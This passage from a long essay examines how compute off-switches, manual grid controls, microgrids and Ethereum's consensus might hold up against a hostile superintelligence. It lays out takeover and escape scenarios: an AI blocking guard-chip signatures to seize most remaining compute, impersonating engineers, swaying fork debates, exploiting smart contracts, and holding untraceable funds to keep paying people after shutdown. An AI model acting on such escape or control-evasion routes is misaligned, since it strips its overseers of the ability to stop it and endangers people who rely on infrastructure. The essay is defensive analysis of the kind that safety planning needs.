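If the chips need signatures from k of n bodies to run, an attacker must capture k bodies to run them against the others' wishes, or block n − k + 1 bodies to stop them. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing k makes one attack harder and the other easier. Making both harder requires adding more bodies.

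The percentages below assume that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of success with each body, independently.

| Signatures required | Bodies needed to keep chips running | Chance | Bodies needed to stop them | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 27.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

The equal odds for two of three are a little misleading, because it is usually easier to keep a body from signing than to take control of it. The attacker needs valid signatures to keep the chips running, but it can stop the chips just by destroying a key, cutting off a building or starting a quarrel that keeps the officials from signing.

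Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, any one body could halt the AI, which suits someone whose main fear is an AI that people can't turn off. Aarne and Petrie also consider a one-of-several rule, under which a licence from any major state would be enough. The states could then shut down somebody's chips only by acting together, which suits someone who mainly fears governments abusing the switch. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

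Under a three-of-three rule, the permanent loss of one body's key could be disastrous, because the other two could not issue a licence. If updates also needed all three signatures, the two remaining bodies could not approve a replacement key either, and every guarded chip in the world would stay off. Each body would need a well-protected backup of its key, perhaps divided among several officials by secret sharing.

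### An off switch worth capturing

The most serious objection to guard processors is that they would give an attacker a single means of stopping most of the world's AI hardware, which no attacker has now. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state might exploit this by freeing its own chips from the guards and then refusing to sign for anyone else's. A superintelligence could do the same. If it held 1 per cent of the world's computing power on unguarded machines and blocked the signatures, shutting down 95 per cent of the total, it would hold a fifth of what was left.

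Buterin's shared signature is only a partial answer, because an attacker that relied on guarded chips would lose them along with everyone else, but one with chips of its own would be unaffected. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the current licence when they can't all agree on a new one, so that no single member could pressure the rest by withholding approval. This would work, but the chips could then keep running with two of three signatures instead of all three, which gives up the easy stop that Buterin wanted. Letting a single approver grant extensions would be riskier still, because it could secretly extend the old rules for its own data centres after everyone else had moved to stricter ones.

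They also suggest a minimum level of AI service that nobody could switch off, such as small clusters of chips and models already known to be safe. Hospitals could then keep their AI during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions. They also note that if the minimum had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

They also argue that any government convinced AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons would impose controls anyway, and that shared, open controls would be better than the alternative. This is a fair reply to people who worry about governments, but it doesn't make the switch less attractive to a superintelligence.

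An unwanted stop seems better than an AI that nobody can turn off, provided the chips come back on afterwards. That is a good reason to keep licences separate from the self-destruct mechanism. A missed signature leaves an accelerator intact, but an attacker that found a way to trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy millions of accelerators. A tamper-evident enclosure has no self-destruct mechanism to trigger, so it would be the safer choice where inspectors could visit often enough. Even a temporary stop would do great harm if water, transport and electricity had come to depend on guarded chips, and the bodies holding the keys might then be afraid to use them.

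## Electricity that can be run by hand

Electricity doesn't have to depend on chips, guarded or not, if engineers keep equipment that works without them. A switch that moves only when somebody pulls a lever can't receive a command over a network, however capable the sender is. Most power equipment worked this way until the late twentieth century, and some still does. Manually operated equipment helped Ukraine restore power in December 2015 after the first power cut publicly attributed to a cyberattack.

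### How crews restored power in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The attackers also wiped computers and ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers, according to an update to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016).

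The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations. E&E News reports that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, so crews could restore power by hand within six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations manually because they could not operate the breakers remotely.

E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, since the outage was short and reached only a small share of Ukraine's customers. It also notes that the three companies were attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely. Manual controls installed beside digital ones therefore helped with the recovery but did not prevent the attack. Preventing it would have required breakers with no remote control.

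The recovery also depended on the attackers doing little damage to the grid's equipment. Crews can close an open breaker by hand, but they can't restart a burnt-out generator that way. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only digital commands. A superintelligence that wanted a long blackout would presumably try to break the machinery, so a grid with hand controls would also need barriers that stop computers from damaging its equipment.

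### Starting from the outcome that must not happen

Idaho National Laboratory has a method for deciding where to put such barriers, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It began in 2016, after researchers concluded that nobody could patch every vulnerability in the country's energy systems, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). The method assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) grants the attacker every password, physical access, expert knowledge of the equipment and all the tools needed. It was written with human attackers in mind, but few other security methods start from assumptions so close to what a superintelligence might achieve.

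The work has four phases. In the first, an electricity company chooses the outcomes it could not accept, such as a transmission failure that costs more than $1 million to repair. Engineers then list events that could cause such an outcome and score them on factors such as the area affected, the length of the outage and the danger to people. In the second phase, they map the equipment, suppliers and staff involved in the worst events, looking for anything the company relies on but hasn't checked. In the third, they plan the attack as an adversary would, working out what the adversary would have to know, obtain and alter.

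In the last phase, engineers try to make it physically impossible to cause the outcome through a computer. For example, a digital controller might run the pump that fills a storage tank, where an overflow might be disastrous. The engineers can put a separate float switch in the tank that cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. The pump then stops, even if the controller commands it to run.

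The float switch works however the attacker got into the controller, including in ways the engineers never thought of, which is a great advantage against an attacker more inventive than they are. But it prevents only an overflow. If emptying the tank would also be disastrous and nobody listed that in the first phase, the switch won't prevent it. The list of unacceptable outcomes, like the specification of a program proved correct, can leave out something important.

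Freeman and colleagues call a barrier of this kind a protection. Where a protection is impossible or too expensive, they settle for mitigations, which make an attack harder to carry out, easier to notice or faster to recover from. The difference matters against a superintelligence because mitigations rely on the defenders being quick or observant enough.

The laboratory first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. More recently it worked with a natural gas company to find out how an attacker could cut off enough gas to affect power stations. The team studied thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. According to Oberhaus, by July 2025 the method had received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018, and researchers had completed over 35 training and security projects with utilities and military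 sites. These figures show that large organisations find the method useful, but they don't measure how well the barriers would withstand a serious attack.

### What the American law produced

Ukraine's experience also led a group of US senators to introduce a bill in June 2016 proposing research into low-tech safeguards. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report on a later version, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), says that the Ukrainian attack could well have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act.

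The law set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, with companies taking part voluntarily. Utility Dive reported that the programme would study "analog and nondigital control systems", among other things. The committee's version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, and gave no agency new powers to regulate.

The published results are mostly documents. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists 20 new categories of vulnerability, model designs for control networks, a searchable table of more than 75 standards, and a national strategy for teaching engineers to consider cyberattacks when they design equipment. All of these could be useful, but none is an analogue controller that a utility could install. Idaho National Laboratory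 has since added training material, including a workbook on substations.

By 2026 governments were putting more effort into planning to work offline. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators of essential services to prepare to disconnect from suppliers' and business networks in a crisis. SecurityWeek reports that operators should be able to keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or months. The American Hospital Association's *CISA announces initiative to bolster critical infrastructure against nation-state cyberattacks* (2026) explains that if isolation fails, they should replace damaged parts or switch to manual operation. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called physical isolation the most effective protection for vital systems, but warned that it would probably force staff to work manually. Both agencies offer guidance,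 which an operator may not have followed by the time it is needed.

### Islanding and black start

Isolating a control network leaves the power lines connected, so a fault elsewhere on the grid can still cause a blackout. Islanding means disconnecting part of an electricity grid from the rest and running it on its own. An island might be a town with a hydroelectric dam, or a single building with solar panels and a battery. A small grid that can run as an island is called a microgrid.

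Supply and demand within the island have to match from second to second. If people switch on more equipment than the generators can supply, the generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls until protective equipment disconnects them. Nobody could adjust the generators quickly enough by hand, and Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that utilities have automated some functions for this reason. The automation needn't be digital. Mechanical governors, which admit more steam or water when a turbine slows, did this job long before computers. Operators can also make balancing easier by switching off nonessential equipment.

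If the island loses all power, someone has to restart it without power from outside, which is called a black start. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps and fans to start, so engineers begin with something that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric plant or a diesel generator with a charged battery. They use it to send power along a line to a larger station, start that station, and connect customers in small blocks so that the sudden demand doesn't stall the generators. Engineers can join two restarted islands only when their voltages match and their currents rise and fall in step.

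Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids after a blackout on 28 April 2025 that was not caused by an attack. Engineers used hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco, and Spain's transmission grid was back about 16 hours after the failure. They had working control rooms and neighbours with power to spare. After an attack on the whole continent, they might have had neither, and the work would surely have taken much longer.

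### Sizing a system for a clinic

A building that can run alone doesn't have to wait for the grid. Consider a clinic that uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a day and must last three days without sun. It needs

10 × 3 = 30 kWh

of usable storage. The capacity on the battery's label has to be larger. Suppose that the inverter, the device that turns the battery's direct current into the alternating current that ordinary appliances use, wastes 10 per cent, and that the staff never drain the battery below 20 per cent because this would shorten its life. The clinic should then buy

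30 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 42 kWh.

The size of the solar array depends on the darkest month in which the clinic has to run. Suppose that a day's light in that month is equivalent to four hours of full sun, and that dirt, heat, wiring and the battery waste a quarter of the energy. To replace one day's use, the clinic needs panels rated at

10 ÷ (4 × 0.75) ≈ 3.3 kilowatts,

or nine panels of 400 watts each. But these would leave almost nothing over to refill the battery after three dark days. To refill it within six days, the panels must supply another 5 kWh a day, which raises the requirement to 15 ÷ (4 × 0.75) = 5 kilowatts, or 13 panels. In a northern winter with only one hour of full sun a day, the same clinic would need 20 kilowatts, or 50 panels, and might do better with a generator and a store of fuel.

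The inverter has to be able to meet the clinic's peak demand. Ten kWh a day averages about 420 watts, but a steriliser can draw 2,000 by itself. The staff can make the battery last longer by choosing what to switch off. If running only the lights and the vaccine refrigerator halved the clinic's use, 30 kWh would last six days instead of three.

### What working by hand costs

Utilities automated their substations largely to save labour. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people on 40-hour weeks. Fifty substations would need about 210 people, and a country with 50,000 would need 210,000. Crews could instead drive between sites, as they did in Ukraine, but they would respond more slowly to faults. Manual operation seems affordable as a fallback for some weeks, or permanently at the few sites where remote control could cause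 a disaster.

Manual operation also requires people who know how to do it. As experienced crews retire, a utility may keep its manual switches but lose the staff who can use them safely. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* reports that CISA wants operators to practise switching to manual operation in drills, not merely plan for it. Drills can also reveal hidden dependencies. For example, the software that engineers need to restore a machine may not start until it contacts the vendor's licensing server, which they can't reach once they have disconnected.

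Hand-operated equipment still wears out. After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC and SANS advised utilities to consider how many spare control devices they would need and to arrange to borrow from one another. Borrowing works when one region has been attacked, but an attack everywhere at once would leave no utility able to lend. The largest transformers are even harder to replace, because utilities keep few spares and a new one can take two years or more to arrive.

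Staff also need instruments they can trust. An attacker can feed false readings to a control room so that operators cut off customers themselves, believing that they are preventing something worse. CISA advises companies to plan as if their control system were actively working against safe operation. An attacker can still partly control a worker who relies on a digital display to decide when to close a manual breaker, so the fallback should include analogue meters. Any new barrier can itself fail or get in the way, and Freeman and colleagues want companies to thoroughly review the costs and new risks before installing one.

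### Inverters that answer to their makers

The clinic's solar system may be open to outside control through its inverter. Many inverters connect to the manufacturer over the internet so that the owner can watch the output on a phone and the company can send updates. Anyone who took control of the manufacturer's servers might be able to switch off all those inverters at once. A million rooftop systems controlled through one company's servers therefore have the same problem of a shared flaw, because a single break-in could affect them all.

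In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere after a remote shutdown. In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters. One of them said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from Chinese suppliers. Nobody has published the technical evidence for these claims, so they deserve some caution. But the shutdown alone shows that a system on the owner's roof can depend on a decision made in another country.

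The danger extends to people without solar panels. The grid of continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to cover the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. If 600,000 inverters supplying 5 kilowatts each stopped at once, the loss would use up the entire reserve. The White House recognised the importance of these devices in its *Energy Modernization Cybersecurity Implementation Plan* (2024), which has separate sections on batteries and inverters.

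CISA recommended in 2016 that utilities ban permanent vendor connections and allow remote access only when the operator opens it, for a limited time. If a vendor only needs to see data, a company can use a data diode, an optical link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Readings can leave through it, but no command can come back, however intelligent the attacker is. But the diode protects only its own link, so an undocumented radio inside the inverter would bypass it.

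The clinic could disconnect its inverter from the internet for a month to check that everything keeps working. It should also test the system with the grid switched off, because ordinary solar inverters shut down in a power cut to protect repair crews from live wires. To run without the grid, the clinic needs a switch that separates it from the grid and an inverter that can set its own voltage and frequency.

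The clinic could run its most important equipment without the inverter. Lamps and some refrigerators run on direct current, so the staff could connect them to the battery through a fuse and a hand switch. Lead-acid batteries can work without any chip, whereas lithium batteries normally need electronics to keep them safe. Lead-acid batteries are heavier and wear out sooner, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for the few circuits that keep patients alive.

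### Physical force and false orders

All these measures were designed against human attackers, so the claim that they would work against a superintelligence is an inference. The inference is strong for a breaker or float switch with no digital parts, because no message can operate it. It is much weaker for whole grids, because few engineers could now list every digital part a grid relies on.

None of the measures protects against physical force. In the first phase of Idaho National Laboratory's method, engineers even discard events that an attacker couldn't cause through computers. Somebody with explosives can destroy a manual substation as easily as a digital one, and a superintelligence with robots, weapons or hired saboteurs could do the same. Thousands of small systems would make it slower to black out a whole country this way, but wouldn't protect any particular clinic.

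An attacker might also trick the crews. Workers in the field usually act on instructions from a control room, so an AI that could imitate an engineer's voice might tell one of them to open a breaker that should stay closed. Crews would need a way to check who is speaking, which might be as simple as a printed list of code words, each used once and then crossed out. Even when the caller gives the right word, workers should be free to refuse any order that would endanger a colleague on the line. Crews would also need a way to talk during a blackout, because the Ukrainian attackers disrupted the companies' telephones as well as their computers.

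## Ethereum, a ledger with no owner

Ethereum is a ledger that has run since 2015 and records who owns a currency called ether. It also runs smart contracts, small programs that hold and move money by fixed rules. Unlike an electricity company, it has no control room that an attacker could imitate. Its designers had thieves, companies and governments in mind, so any claim about how its defences would work against a superintelligence is an inference.

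### How strangers agree on one record

If every computer had one vote, an attacker could win by setting up a million computers. Ethereum instead weights each computer's vote by how much ether its owner has deposited for it as a stake. Running a validator, a computer that votes on which transactions enter the ledger, requires a stake of at least 32 ether.

*Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes how validators vote. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes. In each slot, one randomly chosen validator proposes a block, which is a batch of transactions. A random committee of other validators reruns the transactions, checks the signatures and votes. Every validator votes once per epoch. If two blocks compete, perhaps because one arrived late, validators build on the branch with more votes.

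A recent block can still lose such a contest, so somebody selling a car should wait until the payment is final. The first block of each epoch is a checkpoint, and validators vote for pairs of checkpoints, an earlier one and a later one. Once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for the same pair, the later checkpoint becomes "justified", and the earlier one, already justified in the previous epoch, becomes final. A block normally becomes final in about 13 minutes, after which validators' programs reject any history that leaves it out.

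Requiring two-thirds means that nobody can finalise two conflicting histories without leaving evidence. Suppose that the car's buyer tries to get a second history finalised in which he never paid. Each history needs votes from at least two-thirds of the stake, and

2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3,

so at least a third of the stake must have voted for both. Every vote carries a signature, so anyone can show which validators voted twice.

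Ethereum's software then "slashes" those validators, which means that it destroys some of their stake and expels them. eth2book.info's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's book on the system, gives the main penalty as

min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, S is all the stake slashed within 18 days either side, and T is the total stake. If 1 per cent of the total is slashed in that period, a validator with 32 ether loses about 1 ether. At 10 per cent it loses 9.6, and at a third or more it loses everything. The rule is lenient towards isolated offenders because nearly all of them have been honest owners who ran the same keys on two machines. There is also an immediate penalty, but since an upgrade in 2025 it has been only 1/4096 of the stake, according to the data company Rated.

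### What a share of the stake buys

An attacker's power grows in steps, which *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, another guide on the project's website, sets out.

| Share of stake | What the attacker can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Over one third | Keep new blocks from becoming final | The software drains the attacker's stake |
| 34%, with control over when messages arrive | Finalise two conflicting histories | The attacker loses its stake, and people choose one history |
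| Over half | Decide which new transactions get in | People abandon the attacker's version |
| Two thirds | Finalise what it likes and rewrite the past | People abandon the attacker's version |

An attacker with all the stake could block or reverse payments, but it couldn't spend somebody else's ether or create ether from nothing. Every computer with a full copy of the ledger checks for itself that each block has valid signatures and follows the rules, and it rejects any block that doesn't, however many validators voted for it.

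At the end of 2025, validators had staked roughly 35 million ether, and each ether was worth about $3,000. A newcomer who wanted a third of the total stake would have to add 17.5 million ether, which would cost more than $50 billion even if the buying didn't raise the price. To hold two-thirds, it would need 70 million, more than half of all the ether in existence. It would also have to wait, because the network admits new stake gradually; the guide estimates that doubling the total would take about 200 days.

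The guide argues that these costs would deter an attacker. They would deter a thief, who wants to end up richer, but a superintelligence that needed the ledger disabled for a week might accept losing the money. It also might not have to buy the stake, if it could steal validators' keys or take control of the companies that hold them.

An attacker with two-thirds of the stake can also avoid the automatic penalty. If it only leaves out its enemies' transactions and never votes twice, it breaks no rule that the software can detect, so only people can punish it.

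The rules themselves have had flaws. *Three Attacks on Proof-of-Stake Ethereum*, by Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues, showed that an attacker with a tiny fraction of the stake could disrupt the voting under some conditions. Developers have since changed the rules to close the known gaps. The two-thirds argument is arithmetic, so it holds against any intelligence, but the procedure for choosing between competing branches is more complicated, and a superintelligence might find an unnoticed weakness in it.

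### Recovery by draining stake and by moving to a new fork

If more than a third of the stake stops voting, nothing can become final. After four epochs without finality, or about 26 minutes, the software begins to drain the stake of the absent validators. This is the inactivity leak. According to eth2book.info's *Inactivity leak*, an absent validator's stake after t epochs is roughly

B₀ × e^(−t²/2²⁵),

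where B₀ is what it had at the start. The loss is tiny on the first day and speeds up.

Suppose that validators with 40 of every 100 staked ether disappear. The other 60 must become two-thirds of the remaining stake before the network can finalize blocks again, so the total has to shrink to 90 and the absent validators have to lose a quarter of their stake. The formula shows that this takes about 3,100 epochs, or two weeks. New blocks continue to appear during that time, but they are not final, so a careful seller would not hand over a car for a payment recorded in one.

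The leak applies equally to a validator that has attacked the network and one that somebody has cut off. An attacker with 40 per cent of the stake might silence honest validators holding another 40 per cent. By the same arithmetic, finality would return after two weeks with the attacker holding 40 of the remaining 90, or 44 per cent. That is a modest gain for so much effort, but the attacker could try again.

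If a cut cable or a war split the internet in half, each side would treat the other as offline. Within about a month, each could finalise its own history, leaving two permanent ledgers. Ethereum's designers accepted this risk so that the ledger could keep running through a catastrophe.

Against an attacker with most of the stake, the remaining defence is for honest users to abandon the attacker's version of the ledger. They would install software that continues from a block before the attack and deletes the attacker's stake. The attacker would then own a large share of a ledger that nobody used. People did something similar in 2016, after a thief drained about 3.6 million ether from an investment contract called The DAO. Within weeks, most users moved to a version of the ledger that returned the money. A minority refused on principle, and their version still exists as Ethereum Classic.

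This kind of recovery requires thousands of people to agree on which history is genuine, and a superintelligence could join every discussion under any number of names. Given how persuasive current AI is, this reliance on human agreement seems the weakest part of the design. Rehearsing the recovery, as some in the community have urged, would help, as would agreeing in advance on a simple test, such as phoning each other to compare the hash of the last block that everyone accepted.

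### A bug in 70 per cent of validators and in 20 per cent

Validators can choose among several programs that separate teams have written to the same specification in different programming languages. Suppose validators with 70 per cent of the stake run a program with a bug that makes it accept a block that creates a million ether from nothing.

The other 30 per cent reject the block and continue on a separate branch. But 70 per cent is more than two-thirds, so the bad branch becomes final, possibly within 13 minutes according to eth2book.info's *Diversity*. The correct branch can't finalise anything, and on that branch the leak starts to drain the 70 per cent. The owners of that stake can't fix the bug and switch to the correct branch, because they would be voting against a history they had helped to finalise, and the software would slash them. With 70 per cent of the stake slashed together,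 each owner would lose their whole stake. The alternative is for everyone else to copy the bug and accept the million ether.

If only 20 per cent of validators run the faulty program, the other 80 per cent finalise the correct branch as usual, and most users never notice. The owners of the faulty validators miss some rewards, install a corrected version and rejoin.

The 70 per cent case was close to reality in January 2022, when a program called Prysm appeared to run 68 per cent of validators. Separate programs have also helped against deliberate attacks. According to *Client diversity*, attackers in 2016 badly slowed Geth, then the dominant program, but Ethereum kept operating because other programs did not share the weakness.

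### The Prysm failure of December 2025

At about 02:45 UTC on 4 December 2025, hours after an upgrade to Ethereum, nearly every validator running Prysm began to fall behind. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* explains that the program was exhausting its computers' resources by repeatedly reconstructing old states of the ledger to check certain late votes. The bug had been on test networks for a month without causing trouble.

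Over 42 epochs, validators missed 248 of 1,344 slots, and the share of validators voting fell to 75 per cent. Blocks continued to become final because that share was still above the two-thirds needed, but owners lost about 382 ether in rewards. The Prysm team announced a workaround at 04:34, and by 07:12 more than 95 per cent of validators were voting again. The team judged that the same bug in a program used by over a third of the network would have stopped blocks from becoming final for a time.

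Finality stopped on two consecutive days in May 2023. At the worst point only 31 per cent of validators were voting, and the second stoppage lasted long enough to start the leak for the first time on the live network. The network recovered without anyone intervening. Prysm had only about a third of the network then, but the same unusual votes also overloaded at least one other program, Teku, which had a similar weakness. Programs written by different teams can fail together because they follow the same specification and their developers are tempted to save effort in the same ways.

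All of these were accidents. An attacker could look for a flaw in each program and use them all on the same day.

### The mandate and "sanctuary technologies"

On 13 March 2026, the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that has steered much of Ethereum's development, published a statement of its purpose. The board's announcement, *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026), says one reason is that people increasingly conduct their lives through systems they can't inspect or leave.

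The Ethereum Foundation's mandate (2026) lists four properties that its staff may not trade away: censorship resistance, open source, privacy and security. It also requires them to build without kill switches. The ultimate goal is to pass a "walkaway test", which Ethereum would pass if it could keep working and developing after the Foundation and all of today's main developers disappeared. The Foundation therefore plans to become less important over time, and it states that it can't force anyone to accept an upgrade.

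The mandate's broader aim is "de-totalization", a world in which no organisation or system has complete power over anyone's life. The Foundation compares itself to the Mohists, Chinese philosophers who wrote manuals on defending cities, except that it does not intend to take sides in particular conflicts. The mandate lists many parties who should be unable to "rug" a user (slang for pulling away something the user relies on), including AI, governments, companies and the user's own family. For AI, this is an aspiration, and whether Ethereum can achieve it depends on the voting rules and on how people run them.

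Ten days earlier, Buterin had proposed on X that Ethereum's community see itself as one of many groups building "sanctuary technologies". He meant free, open-source tools that let people work, talk, save and cooperate while withstanding outside pressure. He wanted "digital islands of stability in a chaotic era", and did not want Ethereum to imitate Apple or Google. He hoped such tools would prevent a total victory, whoever won the larger struggles for power. This is more modest than controlling a superintelligence, and it would still be worth something if control failed.

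Buterin's examples included the satellite network Starlink, the messaging service Signal and AI models that people run on their own machines. In an essay for Blockchain Commons, Christopher Allen objects that one company owns Starlink and could change its mind, and that Signal requires a phone number. He thinks Buterin has named a goal without specifying the architecture that would achieve it. Allen is right about Starlink. A service that its owner can switch off protects users only while the owner stays friendly and in charge, and an AI could gain control of the owner.

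The mandate also divided Ethereum's supporters, according to The Defiant's *Is the EF Mandate What Ethereum Needs?*, and some builders considered it too idealistic.

### How independent the validators are

The thresholds assume that the stake belongs to many separate parties. The clearest exception is the software that validators share. After the Prysm failure, the most widely used program was Lighthouse, and several groups have tried to measure its share.

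| Source | What it counted | Date | Lighthouse's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Always | Slots whose proposer used only Lighthouse | December 2025 | 39%, or 45% without unseen slots |
| Lido | Share across the whole network | Late 2025 | 51% |
| Ethernodes | Visible computers, whatever their stake | June 2026 | 55% |

*A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) gives the lowest figure, based on records from one service that passes blocks to proposers. The others come from the staking service Lido, which reports a more even mix among its own validators, and from Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*. *Data Methodology* explains that nobody can be sure which program a validator runs, so every figure is an estimate. But all of them are above a third, so one serious flaw in Lighthouse could stop finality. Validators also need a second program to execute transactions,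 and Geth made up 40 per cent of these in the Ethernodes count.

If five programs each had 20 per cent of the stake, an attacker would need flaws in two of them to stop finality. To finalise a false history, it would need flaws in four, and all four would have to accept the same false block. The programs already exist, so Ethereum could come much closer to this even split without any new invention. But owners have little reason to switch while the popular program works well. Data Always found no marked change in Lighthouse's use in the two weeks after Prysm failed.

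Stake is concentrated too. Lido held roughly a quarter of all staked ether in 2025, although dozens of companies ran the validators. An attacker that captured those companies and two large exchanges would probably control a third of the stake. Many participants also run Ethereum on rented computers. According to counts at the time, roughly a third of Ethereum's visible computers were on Amazon's servers when part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025. The ledger kept running, but some of the services that connect people to it did not.

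Proposers get over 88 per cent of blocks from specialist builders, through a few relays outside the protocol, according to cvj.ch's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026). The Glamsterdam upgrade is meant to make those relays unnecessary, but developers had not yet set a date for it on the main network when The Block published *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

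The Ethereum Foundation concedes that most people reach Ethereum through wallets, exchanges and other services that are partly centralised. A user whose wallet relies on one company's server has to trust that server's data about the ledger. The server can't sign transactions for the user, but it could show a false balance or a payment that never happened. Users can avoid this by running their own copy of the ledger, but few do.

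### Persuading the developers

An attacker that could not outvote the validators might try to change the program they run. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* lists bribery, intimidation, misinformation and infiltration of the developer community, and warns that such attacks may need very little money or technical skill. The Ethereum Foundation's shrinking role helps somewhat, because an attacker would gain less by capturing it. In June 2026 the Foundation parted with 54 people, about a fifth of its staff, according to its *Organizational* (2026). But spreading the same work among more groups also gives an infiltrator more groups to join.

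No developer can force a validator's owner to upgrade, but in an emergency owners tend to follow instructions. On the night of the Prysm failure, the team asked users to add a setting to their configuration, and participation passed 90 per cent within an hour and a half. The instruction worked, but Prysm later admitted that its team had misunderstood the setting. They thought it turned off a faulty feature, when it actually turned on a new one. The episode shows that a convincing message from the right account can change how a large part of the network behaves before many people have examined the message. A superintelligence could exploit this by causing a small failure and then sending out instructions to fix it.

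Developers also have to decide which danger to address first. A large quantum computer could forge Ethereum's signatures, and developers have been aiming for quantum-resistant keys by 2029. In November 2026 the research group Ethlabs proposed moving the target to 2027, because AI may find weaknesses in the mathematics sooner. One of its founders wanted to drop a planned defence against censorship to free up effort for this work. The Block reports that the developers had not decided.

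### AI that robs contracts

Programs on the ledger can contain mistakes even when the voting is sound. If a contract has a mistake that lets a stranger withdraw its money, the validators will carry out the withdrawal correctly and make it final.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a test using 405 contracts that thieves had robbed since 2020. Ten AI models, working on simulated copies of the ledger, together found successful attacks on 207. Some models' training data might have included reports of the thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after March 2025. The three best models succeeded on 19 of these, with simulated takings of up to $4.6 million. The researchers then gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694. Running one of them, GPT-5, over the whole set cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract.

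OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a similar test in February 2026. The share of known flaws that OpenAI's models could exploit had risen from about a third to over 70 per cent in roughly six months. Most of the contracts in both tests were already known to have a flaw, so the success rates are higher than they would be on contracts in general. The search of the 2,849 contracts is more realistic, and it earned barely more than it cost. But the models have improved since, and an attacker who wanted to do damage would not need to make a profit.

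Defenders can run the same search before they launch a contract, also for about a dollar, and can prove important properties of its code, as the seL4 team did. Older contracts are harder to protect, because a contract that nobody can alter can't be repaired, and if the developers kept a key for altering it, an attacker can try to get that key. For a contract that holds a lot of money, a reasonable compromise is to let several key holders change it jointly, but only after a public delay of a few weeks, so that users can withdraw their money first.

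### Money that nobody can freeze

The properties of Ethereum that keep an AI from seizing people's money would also protect money held by an AI. Anyone who can generate a random number can create an Ethereum account without giving a name or using a bank. An AI that had escaped its owners could hold ether, pay people for favours, and set up contracts that kept releasing payments after somebody shut it down.

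This has a precedent with human criminals. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of contracts that conceal where money came from, because North Korean hackers were using it. Nobody could switch the main contracts off, and they kept working. For a time most new blocks left out transactions involving them, yet the transactions still got through, because some proposers accepted them. If a share c of proposers refuse a transaction, it waits on average

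1/(1 − c)

slots. At 80 per cent that is five slots, or one minute, and even at 99 per cent it is only 20 minutes. To keep the transaction out for good, validators with most of the stake would have to reject every block that contained it. An attacker would need exactly the same power to shut out honest users, so Ethereum can't offer it to one side only. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a court had ruled against it.

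However, an AI could not hide its own mind on Ethereum. The network limits the work in each block to 60 million units, according to cvj.ch, and counts an addition as 3 units and a multiplication as 5. A small language model with a billion parameters needs about a billion of each to produce one word. That is 8 billion units, or 133 blocks, which would take the entire network about 27 minutes. Developers hope to raise the limit to 200 million units, which would cut the time to 8 minutes. The AI would have to run on other computers, which people could find and unplug.

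Defenders of unstoppable systems can reply that an AI's money is useful only when somebody accepts it. Companies that rent out servers can ask who their customers are. Exchanges can refuse suspicious deposits, and the issuers of most digital dollars can freeze them, though nobody can freeze ether. The ledger is also public, so investigators can follow payments, but this would be harder if the Ethereum Foundation achieved its aim of privacy by default. An AI could also avoid customer checks by paying a person to rent the servers, as criminals already pay people for the use of bank accounts.

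People could also repeat what they did in 2016 and move to a version of the ledger without the AI's money. This would be much harder than reversing one theft, since the AI could spread its holdings over thousands of ordinary-looking accounts. Users would also learn from each such move that an alarming enough story can get balances deleted, and a superintelligence could tell such a story about its enemies.

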